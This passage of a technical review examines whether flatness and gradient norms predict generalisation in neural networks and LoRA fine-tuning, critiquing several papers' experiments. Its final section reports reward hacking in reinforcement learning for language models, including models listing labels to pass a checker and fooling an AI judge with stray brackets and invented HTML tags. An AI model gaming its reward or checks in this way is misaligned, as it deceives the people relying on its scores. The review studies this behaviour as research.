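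Jiang and colleagues also tested how much each measure helps predict which of two networks has the smaller gap when up to two settings are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best sharpness measure scored 0.054 and the final gradient variance 0.033. Guesses that are right 64 per cent of the time would score roughly 0.054. Sharpness is therefore still linked to the gap after this control, but only weakly.

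The networks were fairly small. None used data augmentation, because networks trained on altered copies of the images often couldn't reach the required training loss.

### The worst case instead of the average

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that averages like Ψ can hide complete failures. They compared pairs of configurations that differ only in learning rate, depth, width, number of training examples, or dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a set of house-number photographs). They trained each configuration with ten random seeds and computed the sign-error, the share of comparisons in which the measure ranks the two networks in the wrong order. A τ of 0.6 corresponds to a sign-error of 0.2, and random guessing gives a sign-error of 0.5.

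Across 24 measures and 1.6 million comparisons, every measure had at least one pair of configurations for which it was wrong every time.

They discarded pairs whose gaps differed by less than the noise between runs. This left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between different widths.

Most measures correctly predicted that more training data shrinks the generalisation gap, but the effect of depth was much harder to predict. One flatness measure from a PAC-Bayesian bound worked when the depth went from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5, and almost all its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10. When the learning rate changed, measures based on the size of the weights did better than the others, although sharpness had predicted the effect of learning rate well in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The two sets of networks differ in several ways; for example, most of the earlier ones used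 dropout and none of the later ones did.

A single failure among thousands of comparisons doesn't refute a link between sharpness and the generalisation gap, because another effect of the changed setting can outweigh the effect of sharpness. But after such a failure, lower sharpness alone is not enough to infer a smaller gap in an untested setting.

Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain how a correct bound can stop being informative. One bound on its error grows with the length of its weight vector. Doubling the weights after training doubles that length but leaves every prediction the same. The length predicts the error only when it results from training, so changing it directly makes it uninformative. The same applies to the weight gradient norm when the weights are rescaled.

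### Fine-tuned models and shifted data

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the study most relevant to fine-tuning. They measured sharpness in modern image and language models, several of them pre-trained, and compared only networks with the same architecture and training data.

Most of their measures were forms of adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size and so doesn't change when the weights are rescaled. They also computed versions that normalise the network's outputs, so that a network doesn't look flatter just because it is more confident.

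They correlated sharpness mainly with test error. Using the generalisation gap instead made little difference on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 the two measures are nearly the same because the training error was at most 1 per cent. A positive τ means that flatter networks tended to make fewer errors. Each range below covers 12 versions of sharpness, or 48 for CIFAR-10.

| Networks | Test data | Range of τ |
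|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet from scratch | ImageNet | −0.55 to 0.46 |
| 54 vision transformers pre-trained on a larger image set and fine-tuned on ImageNet | ImageNet | −0.49 to −0.02 |
| 72 CLIP models, all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet | ImageNet | −0.21 to 0.20 |
| The same CLIP models | ImageNet-R | −0.62 to 0.26 |
| The same CLIP models | ImageNet-A | −0.67 to 0.23 |
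| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI | MNLI | −0.37 to 0.05 |
| The same BERT models | HANS, word-overlap part | −0.58 to −0.09 |
| Up to 200 ResNets trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 | −0.53 to 0.30 |
| Up to 200 vision transformers trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 | −0.68 to −0.04 |

The best result for flatness came from the transformers trained on ImageNet from scratch, where average sharpness with normalised outputs had a τ between 0.42 and 0.46. For the transformers pre-trained on the larger image set, the same measure had a τ between −0.25 and −0.11, and all 12 versions had a negative τ. The pre-trained transformers also generalised better than those trained from scratch, although their worst-case sharpness was much higher.

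CLIP is a model pre-trained on images and their captions. The fine-tuned versions differed in learning rate, number of epochs, weight decay and other settings. Sharpness had almost no correlation with their errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, and ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, 11 of the 12 versions of sharpness had a negative τ, so flatter models usually did worse.

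Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains this. A high learning rate leads to flatter models but also changes the pre-trained features more, and those features work better on unfamiliar images because they were learned from a much larger dataset. This is like the five-network example, except that here the learning rate makes flatness look harmful. Errors on shifted images are also not direct evidence about the generalisation gap.

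The BERT language models differ only in their random seed, so the learning rate can't explain differences between them. They all had nearly the same error on the test set of MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so there was little variation to predict. The HANS test is more informative because models that rely on shortcuts, such as counting shared words, get it wrong. On its word-overlap part, the error ranged from 45 to 95 per cent, and all 12 versions of sharpness had a negative τ with it, meaning that sharper models tended to depend less on the shortcut.

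These fine-tuning tests updated whole networks on ImageNet and MNLI, which each have hundreds of thousands of training examples or more. They therefore can't establish what happens when someone trains a LoRA adapter on 1,000 examples.

They do, however, test something close to the gradient claim, because worst-case sharpness at a small radius mostly measures slope away from a minimum. In the adaptive version that Andriushchenko and colleagues used, where ρ limits the relative change of each weight separately, it is approximately

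ρ · Σⱼ |wⱼ| · |∂L/∂wⱼ|

This is a weight gradient norm in which each entry counts in proportion to the size of its weight, computed here on batches of 256 training examples. At the smallest radius, the correlations with ImageNet test error were:

| Networks | τ with normalised outputs | τ without |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.09 | −0.42 |
| Pre-trained on a larger image set | −0.49 | −0.13 |
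| Fine-tuned from CLIP | −0.04 | 0.19 |

If smaller gradients reliably went with better generalisation, these numbers should be clearly positive.

The CIFAR-10 experiments tested whether the negative results came from using transformers, large datasets or networks that hadn't converged. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks did generalise better, but the correlation did not hold when networks with different augmentation were pooled. Adaptive sharpness, which is invariant to rescaling, didn't improve the correlation for the ResNets. Ordinary sharpness had a τ between 0.14 and 0.30, while 14 of the 16 adaptive versions without normalised outputs had a negative τ. For the transformers, all 48 correlations were negative.

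Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that no single version of sharpness can work for all data. They return to the diagonal linear network, where suitable scaling makes average sharpness equal the sum of the absolute coefficients and worst-case sharpness equal the largest absolute coefficient. For a model with coefficients (1.5, 0), both are 1.5. For (1, 1), average sharpness is 2 and worst-case sharpness is 1. Average sharpness therefore favours the first model, which is better if the true function depends on few inputs, while worst-case sharpness favours the second, which is better if the function depends on many.

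### The largest eigenvalue and the spread of curvature

Several papers test the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian on its own. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022), found that it doesn't always predict generalisation, even for networks trained by standard methods. Yoshida and Miyato had found something similar in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017). For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 without regularisation, larger batches led to larger eigenvalues, which fits the flatness argument. But regularised networks tended to have larger eigenvalues than unregularised ones and still generalised better.

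The largest Hessian eigenvalue is also an unreliable guide to when to stop training. In *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025), choosing the epoch where this eigenvalue was lowest gave 55.4 per cent accuracy for one network, while another criterion based on the Hessian gave 56.9 per cent. For a second network, the two criteria differed by only 0.4 points.

*Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026), by contrast, reports that an upper bound on the largest Hessian eigenvalue is associated with test performance. About 90 per cent of the solutions examined had small bounds, and the association depends on comparing them with a minority of very sharp outliers. Such a comparison can identify badly trained networks without ranking the good ones.

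Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, propose that what matters is how evenly the curvature is spread. They divide the eigenvalues of one layer's Hessian by their sum, so that they add up to 1 like probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and compute the Rényi entropy

(1/(1 − α)) · log(Σᵢ pᵢ^α)

where α is a positive number other than 1. The sharpness is minus this entropy, so it is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal. With α = 2, eigenvalues of 1 and 1 give −0.69, and eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1 give −0.10, although the trace is 2 in both cases. Rescaling whole layers doesn't change the measure. Zhang, Sun and Liu report strong and consistent correlations with generalisation.

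Even if those correlations hold up, they wouldn't support the argument about small gradients. Halving every eigenvalue leaves Rényi sharpness unchanged, so the measure doesn't reflect the overall curvature that a gradient penalty is supposed to reduce. It also gives the wrong ranking in Harwani's example of learning the product of two inputs, where the generalising network counts as sharper than the memorising one. The memorising network has 100 equal eigenvalues and an entropy of log 100 ≈ 4.6, while the generalising network has only 48 active weights, so its entropy is at most log 48 ≈ 3.9.

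One of the paper's two generalisation bounds also depends only weakly on the measure. For a layer with a million weights, the entropy lies between 0 and 13.8. If the bound's other terms stay fixed, moving the entropy across this whole range changes the bound by less than 0.01 with 50,000 training examples and by about 0.06 with 1,000.

### Gradient curves in adapter papers

Papers on adapters sometimes treat low gradient norms during training as evidence of flatness without measuring sharpness. *SaMA* (Nguyen and Tong, 2026) proposes an adapter built from two sparse matrices, which can change a weight matrix in more independent directions than a LoRA adapter of the same size. On a set of commonsense questions, a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model averaged 82.8 per cent with this adapter and 76.7 per cent with LoRA, which trained twice as many weights. *SaMA* also plots the gradient norms during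 training, normalised by the number of trained weights, and describes the lower curves as "suggesting flatter minima".

Dividing the gradient's length by the number of weights can lower a curve by itself. If every entry of the gradient is 0.001, the gradient has length 1 for a million weights and 2 for four million. The normalised values are 0.000001 and 0.0000005, so the larger adapter's value is half as large although its gradient is twice as long. Nguyen and Tong observe that the normalised norms tend to fall as the number of weights grows, as this division would produce.

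Two adapters with different weights can also make the same change to the network, so one can have a smaller gradient than the other even though G, the gradient for the full matrix, is the same for both.

Nguyen and Tong examined the loss around their adapter directly on a small matrix-approximation task. The loss rose more slowly in a random direction than it did around LoRA. They acknowledge that the relation between flatness and generalisation depends on the choice of weights and the definition of sharpness, and needs more study.

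Their language-model curves don't show whether the loss is flatter around the final model or whether the adapter has a smaller generalisation gap at the same training loss. The higher accuracy could come simply from the adapter's greater flexibility. A fairer comparison would hold training loss equal and measure G for the merged matrix W₀ + ΔW, which has the same meaning for every adapter.

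## Experiments that control gradients during fine-tuning

Flatness and accuracy can be correlated because some training setting affects both. Experiments can avoid this problem by training the same adapter on the same data with and without a method that should lower the gradients. Several groups have done this, and most report higher accuracy with the method. But each method also changes other things, such as how far the network moves from its pre-trained state, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that smaller gradients caused it.

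### How PACE trains an adapter

PACE runs each training batch through the network twice, multiplying the adapter's output by different random noise each time, and penalises the difference between the network's two outputs. The noise has mean 1 and standard deviation σ, which falls linearly from the first block of the network to the last. The training objective is the ordinary loss from the first pass plus λ times the squared difference. At test time there is no noise.

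For images, Ni and colleagues mainly used ViT-B/16, a transformer pre-trained on a large set of labelled photographs. They started from a strong baseline that combines two adapters. One changes each frozen weight by a trained proportion, and the other shifts each layer's output by a trained amount. They tuned this baseline's rank, learning rate and weight decay separately for each dataset. For text, the baseline was plain LoRA.

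| Test | Network | Baseline | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 image tasks with 1,000 training examples each, average accuracy | ViT-B/16 | 76.4 | 79.0 |
| ImageNet with 16 training images per class, average over five test sets | ViT-B/16 | 44.8 | 46.3 |
| Six GLUE text tasks, average score | RoBERTa-base | 86.6 | 87.6 |
| GSM-8K maths word problems, accuracy | Phi-3-mini | 75.66 | 78.77 |

PACE raised accuracy on 18 of the 19 small image tasks and left it at 99.4 per cent on the other, a set of flower photographs. On CIFAR-100 with 1,000 training images, it added 4.1 to 4.3 points on three different pre-trained networks, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. The gain was larger when training data were scarce, as expected if PACE narrows the generalisation gap. On five fine-grained image datasets, it added 0.7 points on average with the full training sets and 3.0 points with a tenth of them.

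The gains on text tasks are less certain. About three-quarters of the one-point gain on GLUE comes from two tasks, judging grammar (CoLA) and spotting paraphrases (MRPC). The GSM-8K test has 1,319 questions, so a gain of 3.11 points is 41 more correct answers. That is about two standard errors if the two models' mistakes are independent, and more than two if the models tend to miss the same questions.

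Ni and colleagues average their results over three random seeds but don't report standard deviations. Their baseline's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 74.9 per cent in the main results and 74.6 per cent in a comparison of training times, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Differences of a few tenths of a point are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

The second pass raises the training time on CIFAR-100 from 29 to 53 minutes. A faster version, which compares each output with the one stored from the previous epoch, takes 29 minutes and reaches 78.3 per cent, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

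### Gradients on the validation set

To check that PACE lowers gradients, Ni and colleagues tracked the gradient norm during training on CIFAR-100 and on Camelyon, a set of tissue images. They computed the norm on the validation set and summed it over the layers. On both tasks, PACE had a smaller gradient norm than the baseline and a smaller gap between training and validation accuracy.

The comparison is hard to interpret because it uses the gradient on validation data. The loss gradient shrinks with the errors, so a network that makes fewer validation errors will tend to have a smaller validation gradient even if its output is just as sensitive to the weights. PACE cut the test error on CIFAR-100 from 25.1 to 21.0 per cent, a relative fall of 16 per cent, and that alone could shrink the validation gradient by a similar fraction. Better generalisation may therefore have caused the smaller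 gradients, rather than the reverse. The validation gradient also differs from the one in Theorem 1, which is the gradient on the training data.

Another experiment varied λ from 0.001 to 50,000. Larger values steadily lowered the gradient norm under PACE, but a penalty on distance from the pre-trained outputs changed it unpredictably. The steady fall supports the claim in Theorem 2 that the consistency loss penalises slopes. But the plots leave out the accuracy at each λ, and the search for the best settings tried no λ above 1, so the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy rises as the gradient falls.

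### The ablation

In the most informative experiment, Ni and colleagues added one component at a time to the same baseline, using CIFAR-100 with 1,000 training images and ImageNet with 16 images per class. The ImageNet column below shows average accuracy across ordinary photographs and four shifted test sets.

| Added to the baseline | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9 | 44.8 |
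| SAM | 75.4 | 45.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.8 | 44.9 |
| Penalty on distance from the pre-trained outputs | 76.6 | 45.4 |
| The same, plus a gradient penalty | 74.9 | 44.8 |
| Penalty on distance from the pre-trained weights (L2SP) | 75.9 | 45.2 |
| Penalty on distance from the pre-trained features (DELTA) | 76.4 | 45.2 |
| Projection towards the pre-trained weights (FTP) | 76.2 | 45.5 |
| Noise on the adapter, without the consistency loss | 77.4 | 45.1 |
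| Consistency loss with noise on the whole layer | 75.9 | 44.8 |
| Consistency loss with dropout as the noise | 78.3 | 45.9 |
| PACE | 79.0 | 46.3 |

SAM and the gradient penalty, which act on gradients most directly, produced the smallest gains. On CIFAR-100, SAM gained 0.5 points and the gradient penalty 0.9, compared with 4.1 for PACE. On ImageNet, they gained 0.2 and 0.1, compared with 1.5 for PACE. But Ni and colleagues don't report the gradient norms of these runs. If the penalty lowered the gradients as much as PACE did, its small gain is strong evidence against the claim that smaller gradients produce PACE's gain. If it barely lowered them, the result is only evidence that the penalty was poorly tuned.

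The results with the combined penalty suggest that the settings may have been bad. Penalising distance from the pre-trained outputs gave 76.6 per cent accuracy, and adding a gradient penalty lowered it to 74.9. A weak enough gradient penalty changes almost nothing, so a thorough search should have found a combination that scored about 76.6. Either the search left out weak penalties, or the results vary by more than a point between runs. Both possibilities make the 0.9-point gain from the gradient penalty alone less reliable.

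The benefit of the noise depends heavily on where it is added. By the reasoning behind Theorem 2, noise on a whole layer's output penalises the gradients of all its weights, including frozen ones, in proportion to their size. This is closer than noise on the adapter to the whole-network flatness in Theorem 1, yet it gained only 1.0 point on CIFAR-100 and nothing on ImageNet. Ni and colleagues see this as evidence that PACE works partly by keeping the network close to its pre-trained state. Another possible explanation is that noise on the whole layer makes training harder by disturbing features the network needs.

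### Moving the factors and moving the weights

SAM can do little for LoRA for a reason specific to adapters. SAM's uphill move changes only the trained weights, which in LoRA are the two matrices A and B and not the full weights W₀ + BA. If the moves are E_A and E_B, the full matrix changes by

(B + E_B)(A + E_A) − BA = E_B A + B E_A + E_B E_A

The size of this change depends on how the product is split between the adapter's two factors. Suppose each factor is a single weight with a perturbation radius of 0.1. At A = B = 1, the largest possible change in the product is 1.1 × 1.1 − 1 = 0.21. At B = 10 and A = 0.1, the product is still 1, so the network is the same, but the largest possible change is 10.1 × 0.2 − 1 = 1.02. Perturbing the full weight with the same radius would change it by at most 0.1 in both cases.

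The direction of the perturbation is restricted too. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix and r = 8, small changes to A and B can move the matrix in only about 16,000 of its million independent directions. The loss could be sharp in all the others and SAM would not detect it.

In *EFlat-LoRA*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to perturb the full weights while training only the factors B and A. The gradients for B and A are GAᵀ and BᵀG, where G is the gradient for the full matrix. The method estimates G from these using pseudo-inverses, which approximate an inverse for matrices that have none. It then converts the resulting uphill perturbation into a change to B, leaving A fixed. The faster version also replaces SAM's extra gradient with a running average of earlier perturbations, so training takes 1.1 to 1.2 times as long as LoRA instead of about twice as long. The published paper, *Efficiently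 Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2026), calls the method EFMLoRA.

This fixes the problem of scale, because the radius now refers to the full matrix, but the directions are still restricted. Recovering G from GAᵀ gives only the part of G whose rows are combinations of the rows of A, and a change to B can change the full matrix only by adding rows of that kind. With r = 8, that leaves 8,000 directions, half as many as SAM reaches by moving both factors. Deng and colleagues claim that the loss after their move matches the highest loss within the radius in the full space, but this holds only if the rows of the steepest direction are combinations of the rows of A.

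### Methods that seek flat minima for adapters

*LoRA-GGPO* (Chang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the merged matrix, with more noise on rows that have large weights or large gradients. The noise can move the matrix in any direction and doesn't require computing a second gradient. *GLAD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages the ordinary gradient and the SAM gradient, after removing any component of the SAM gradient that opposes the ordinary one. When there is nothing to remove, this is the gradient penalty of Zhao, Zhang and Hu with strength 0.05, which is half the length of the uphill move. *5% > 100%* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes FlatPO, which makes a SAM move in only the 5 per cent of trainable weights with the largest gradients.

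| Method | Test | Plain LoRA | Closest competitor | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFMLoRA | Eight GLUE tasks, RoBERTa-large | 88.4 | 88.9 (LoRA with a penalty on unbalanced factors) | 89.4 |
| LoRA-GGPO | Five GLUE tasks, T5-base | 82.1 | 88.4 (LoRA-Pro) | 88.7 |
| Gradient rule in GLAD | 11 image sets, classes seen in training | 84.5 | 83.8 (SAM) | 84.6 |
| Gradient rule in GLAD | 11 image sets, new classes | 74.2 | 76.5 (SAM) | 76.6 |
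| FlatPO | Four text tasks on three language models, average | 77.3 | 78.2 (GAM, which penalises the longest nearby gradient) | 79.1 |

The papers on the first three methods report no measurements of sharpness. Their tables show accuracy, and EFMLoRA's also show running time and memory. Deng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their results "verify that the generalization of LoRA is closely related to sharpness". Higher accuracy can't verify this, because the method could have helped for some other reason. Zhu and colleagues define a measure of sharpness, but it is the size of each trainable weight's gradient, which is a slope and not a curvature. It is zero at a perfect fit and changes when A and B are rescaled.

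LoRA-GGPO's large lead over plain LoRA comes mostly from two tasks on which plain LoRA apparently learned almost nothing, so it has little to do with overfitting. More than nine-tenths of the lead comes from MRPC, where LoRA scored 68.38 per cent, and CoLA, where it scored 69.35. A model that always answers "paraphrase" would also score 68.38 on MRPC, because 279 of the 408 pairs in the validation set are paraphrases. Accepting every sentence on CoLA gives about 69.1. LoRA-GA and LoRA-Pro bring the adapter's updates closer to those of full fine-tuning and are not designed to find flat minima, yet they reached averages of 87.8 and 88.4. The relevant margin for flatness is therefore LoRA-GGPO's lead over LoRA-Pro, which is 0.26 points in Chang and colleagues' table, though their text gives it as 1.26. The standard deviations for LoRA-GGPO on the five tasks range from 0.17 to 0.56.

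In GLAD, the gradient rule improved accuracy by only 0.1 points on new images of the classes used in training, while SAM reduced it by 0.7 points. This test is the closest to the generalisation gap as defined here. Both methods improved accuracy by over 2 points on classes not used in training, where the test data come from a different source than the training data.

Zhu and colleagues' gains are consistent across tasks. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that handles images and text. On the seven tests scored as percentages, FlatPO with LoRA gained 1.8 to 3.1 points over ordinary training, and SAM gained 0.8 to 2.2. FlatPO's lead over SAM, which averaged 78.0 on the text tasks, is puzzling because the two methods should move the weights in nearly the same direction. Zhu and colleagues found that the top 5 per cent of weights account for over 60 per cent of the summed gradient sizes.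 If the gradients are roughly even in size within that group and within the rest, the group holds about 98 per cent of the gradient's squared length, and FlatPO's move is within 9 degrees of SAM's. Such a small difference in direction seems unlikely to explain a gain of more than a point.

By contrast, Han and colleagues, whose work on grokking came up earlier, found that a flatness penalty made little difference. They fine-tuned two small language models, TinyBERT and DistilGPT2, on SST-5, which asks for a five-grade rating of film-review sentences, and both performed about as well with the penalty as without it. Deng and colleagues also tested on SST-5, with only a few training examples. EFMLoRA scored 54.7 per cent and plain LoRA 52.3, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 2.9, so the 2.4-point gain is hard to distinguish from zero.

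### Other explanations for the gains

These methods may instead work by keeping the network close to its pre-trained state. In the ablation, the four methods that do only this beat both SAM and the gradient penalty in all sixteen comparisons on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though by only 0.1 to 1.2 points. Theory also supports this explanation, since a PAC-Bayesian bound with its prior centred at the pre-trained weights grows with distance from those weights. PACE does keep its outputs closer to the pre-trained ones than the baseline does.

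The same explanation may apply to GLAD, which penalises departures from the original CLIP's predictions. The original CLIP already scores 74.2 per cent on new classes. The ablation has no separate row for the penalty, and its baseline has the same scores as the plain LoRA method from earlier work, so some of the gain on new classes may come from the penalty and not from the gradient rule.

But closeness can't fully explain PACE, because adapter noise alone gained 2.5 points on CIFAR-100 without any penalty on distance, while the best of the four methods gained 1.7.

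The noise could be acting as data augmentation. On the 19 small tasks, Ni and colleagues only resized the images, so the baseline trained on the same 1,000 images for 300 epochs. Noise in the adapter makes each pass different, much as random crops and flips would. In the ImageNet experiment, which used strong image augmentation, noise alone gained only 0.3 points. The consistency loss added a similar amount on both datasets, 1.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 on ImageNet. We would expect this pattern if much of the noise's benefit on CIFAR-100 came from replacing missing augmentation. The datasets also differ in size and in how the tests were done, so the comparison is only suggestive.

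The noise results don't rule out flatness as an explanation, though. Multiplying each adapter weight by independent noise with mean 1 and a small standard deviation σ raises the average training loss by about ½σ² Σⱼ Δwⱼ²Hⱼⱼ, where Δwⱼ is the adapter's change to weight j and Hⱼⱼ is the curvature for that weight. Training with noise therefore penalises curvature in the weights that the adapter has changed. This approximation is poor at the σ of 1 or more that Ni and colleagues included in their search. Noise that large is closer to dropout, since switching off half the features at random and doubling the rest also gives a multiplier with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Replacing the Gaussian noise with dropout lowered PACE's accuracy by only 0.7 points on CIFAR-100.

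Unequal tuning is harder to rule out. Ni and colleagues fixed the settings of the tuned baseline but searched 30 combinations of λ and σ for PACE. They also tuned the other methods in the ablation, but don't say how many settings they tried. If repeated runs of one method have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 30 equally good settings looks about 1 point better than it is when the same data are used to choose and to report. For the main results they avoided this bias by choosing settings on 200 held-out training images, but for the ablation they say only that they report the best results. A 1-point bias would still leave about 3 points of PACE's 4.1-point gain, so tuning can't explain all of it, but it could explain all of the difference between SAM, the gradient penalty and the baseline.

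EFMLoRA shows how much the choice of setting can matter. With the model Qwen-VL-Chat, Deng and colleagues tried four perturbation radii:

| Radius | ScienceQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 90.1 | 50.7 |
| 0.05 | 90.0 | 51.7 |
| 0.1 | 90.0 | 50.6 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 51.0 |
| 0.6 | 89.6 | 50.0 |

The reported gains of 1.5 and 1.0 points come from the best radius in each column, and that radius differs between the two tests. The gains average 0.2 and 0.1 points over all four radii. Five of the eight runs scored below plain LoRA. In the RoBERTa-large comparison, the scores for plain LoRA come from an earlier paper, so differences in the training setup could also contribute to the gain.

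### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would train seven versions of one adapter on the same 1,000 images:

1. the baseline
2. the baseline with random crops and flips
3. the baseline with adapter noise
4. PACE
5. a penalty on distance from the pre-trained outputs
6. a gradient penalty strong enough to match PACE's gradient norm
7. PACE with an extra term that holds the gradient norm at the baseline's level

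Each version would get 30 tuning runs on held-out images, then ten final runs with different seeds. All final runs would stop at the same training loss, measured without noise, so that their gradients could be compared fairly. The researchers would record each final run's gradient norm for the merged weights on the training data, its curvature, its distance from the pre-trained outputs and the gap between its training and test loss.

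Versions 6 and 7 are the most informative. If small gradients cause the gain, version 6 should be nearly as accurate as PACE and version 7 should fall back towards the baseline. If staying close to the pre-trained outputs causes it, accuracy should depend on the distance from those outputs, whatever the gradient norm is. If the noise mainly makes up for missing augmentation, repeating the comparison with crops and flips in every version should show a much smaller gain for PACE.

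If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, ten seeds would give a standard error of about 0.2 points on the difference between two versions, compared with 0.4 with three seeds. One graphics processor of the kind Ni and colleagues used could finish all 280 runs in about ten days if none takes longer than the 53 minutes that PACE takes on CIFAR-100.

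## Gradient penalties in reinforcement learning for language models

The networks in the experiments so far learned from examples with known answers. Developers also fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for those that score well. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that a gradient penalty helps here too, but in a different way, by keeping the model in regions where the scores are accurate.

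### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

In their setup, the model samples several answers to each prompt and a scorer gives each one a reward. Training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The scorer can be a reward model (a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers), a rule, such as a check that the final number is right, or another language model acting as a judge. Their scores are all proxies for the true reward, which is how good the answer really is.

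Reward hacking happens when the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to infer logical rules from examples stopped inferring rules. As Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the models often list each example's label instead, which passes because the checker looks only at those labels. In one run, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on school maths problems with a judge providing the reward, and its accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. A smaller model fooled the same judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

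This problem differs from the ordinary generalisation gap. The amount by which the proxy reward on the training prompts overstates the true reward on new prompts is the sum of two differences:

(proxy on training prompts − proxy on new prompts) + (proxy on new prompts − true reward on new prompts)

The first difference is the generalisation gap, measured in rewards instead of losses, and it shrinks as the number of prompts grows. The second comes from errors in the scorer. For example, a judge that gives full marks for stray brackets would still do so with unlimited prompts. The bounds in earlier sections cover only the first difference.

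The usual defence against reward hacking is a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from the starting model's answer probabilities. A reward model learns from comparisons of the starting model's answers, so it is most reliable near them. *Correlated Proxies* uses this idea in its definition of reward hacking, in which the proxy correlates with the true reward on a reference model's answers but the correlation breaks down under optimisation. But the penalty limits what the model can learn and doesn't repair the proxy, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

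### From flat optima to accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues measure a proxy's accuracy with the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. It assumes that people prefer answer a₁ to a₂ with probability σ(R*(a₁) − R*(a₂)), where R* is the true reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The Bradley–Terry loss of a proxy R is high when R assigns low probability to the choices people make between the current model's answers. Ideally, training would maximise the proxy reward minus this loss, but that would require new human comparisons throughout training. They therefore replace the loss with a gradient penalty and maximise

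J(w) − γ‖∇J(w)‖²

where J(w) is the average proxy reward at weights w and γ is the strength of the penalty. Their justification has three steps.

The first is that the penalty favours flat maxima, where small changes to the weights barely lower J.

The second step connects flatness in the weights to the answers. It treats an answer as a point in space: the mean answer, which depends on the weights, plus Gaussian noise Z. The proxy must be smooth, so that its slope changes by at most β per unit of distance between answers. Suppose that moving the weights by up to ρ lowers the average proxy reward by at most h, and that these moves shift the mean answer by up to D. Proposition 3.3 defines

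G = h/D + βD/2 + β · E‖Z‖

where E‖Z‖ is the average length of the noise. For two independent answers a₁ and a₂, and any K and δ with K/δ > G,

P(‖a₁ − a₂‖ ≤ δ and |R(a₁) − R(a₂)| > K) ≤ 2P(‖Z‖ > (K/δ − G)/β)

In words, the model rarely writes two similar answers with very different proxy rewards. G limits the slope at the mean answer, and the slope grows by at most β per unit of distance, so two similar answers can differ that much in reward only if at least one is far from the mean. With one-dimensional answers, noise of standard deviation 0.1, β = 1, D = 0.5 and K/δ = 0.8, the bound is 0.0004 for h = 0.05 but 0.97, which is almost vacuous, for h = 0.2.

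The third step assumes that the true reward changes by at most c per unit of distance. Two similar answers then have similar true rewards, so a steep pair shows that the proxy is wrong. If p is the probability of a steep pair and K > cδ, Proposition 3.4 gives

Bradley–Terry loss of R − Bradley–Terry loss of R* ≥ 2(σ(K) − σ(cδ))² · p

With K = 2 and cδ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.13p. It can never exceed 0.5p.

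### Gaps in the argument

Together, the two propositions don't show that a flat maximum implies an accurate proxy. Proposition 3.3 gives an upper limit on p, and Proposition 3.4 gives a lower limit on the proxy's error that grows with p. A flat maximum therefore makes the lower limit small, but the error can still be large. For example, the proxy R = −R* is as smooth as the true reward and ranks every pair of answers in the wrong order.

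Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may favour flat but wrong maxima, that it could then even cause reward hacking, and that the gradient norm would be a misleading warning signal. The first version of their paper, from February 2026, was titled *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The conference version changed "Prevents" to "Mitigates".

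Proposition 3.3 also has an internal problem, because flatness doesn't affect its bound. The proof considers one prompt and assumes that changes to the weights can move the mean answer in every direction. At any maximum, sharp or flat, the slope of J with respect to the weights is zero, so under that assumption the slope of the noise-averaged proxy with respect to the mean answer must be zero too. The two terms of G that involve flatness then drop out, leaving G = β · E‖Z‖. In the example, G becomes 0.08 and the bound is about one in a trillion for both values of h. The limit on steep pairs comes from β, a property of the proxy that training the model doesn't change. Flatness might matter in a version that measured β only around the model's own answers, or in one with many prompts, where only the average slope has to be zero.

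The proof also uses a larger D than it can justify. It shows that the mean answer moves by at most about ρ times its largest response per unit of weight change, but the proof needs every shift of length D to be reachable. If the answer moves by 1 unit per unit of weight change in one direction and by 0.01 in another, ρ = 0.1 guarantees only D = 0.001, not 0.1.

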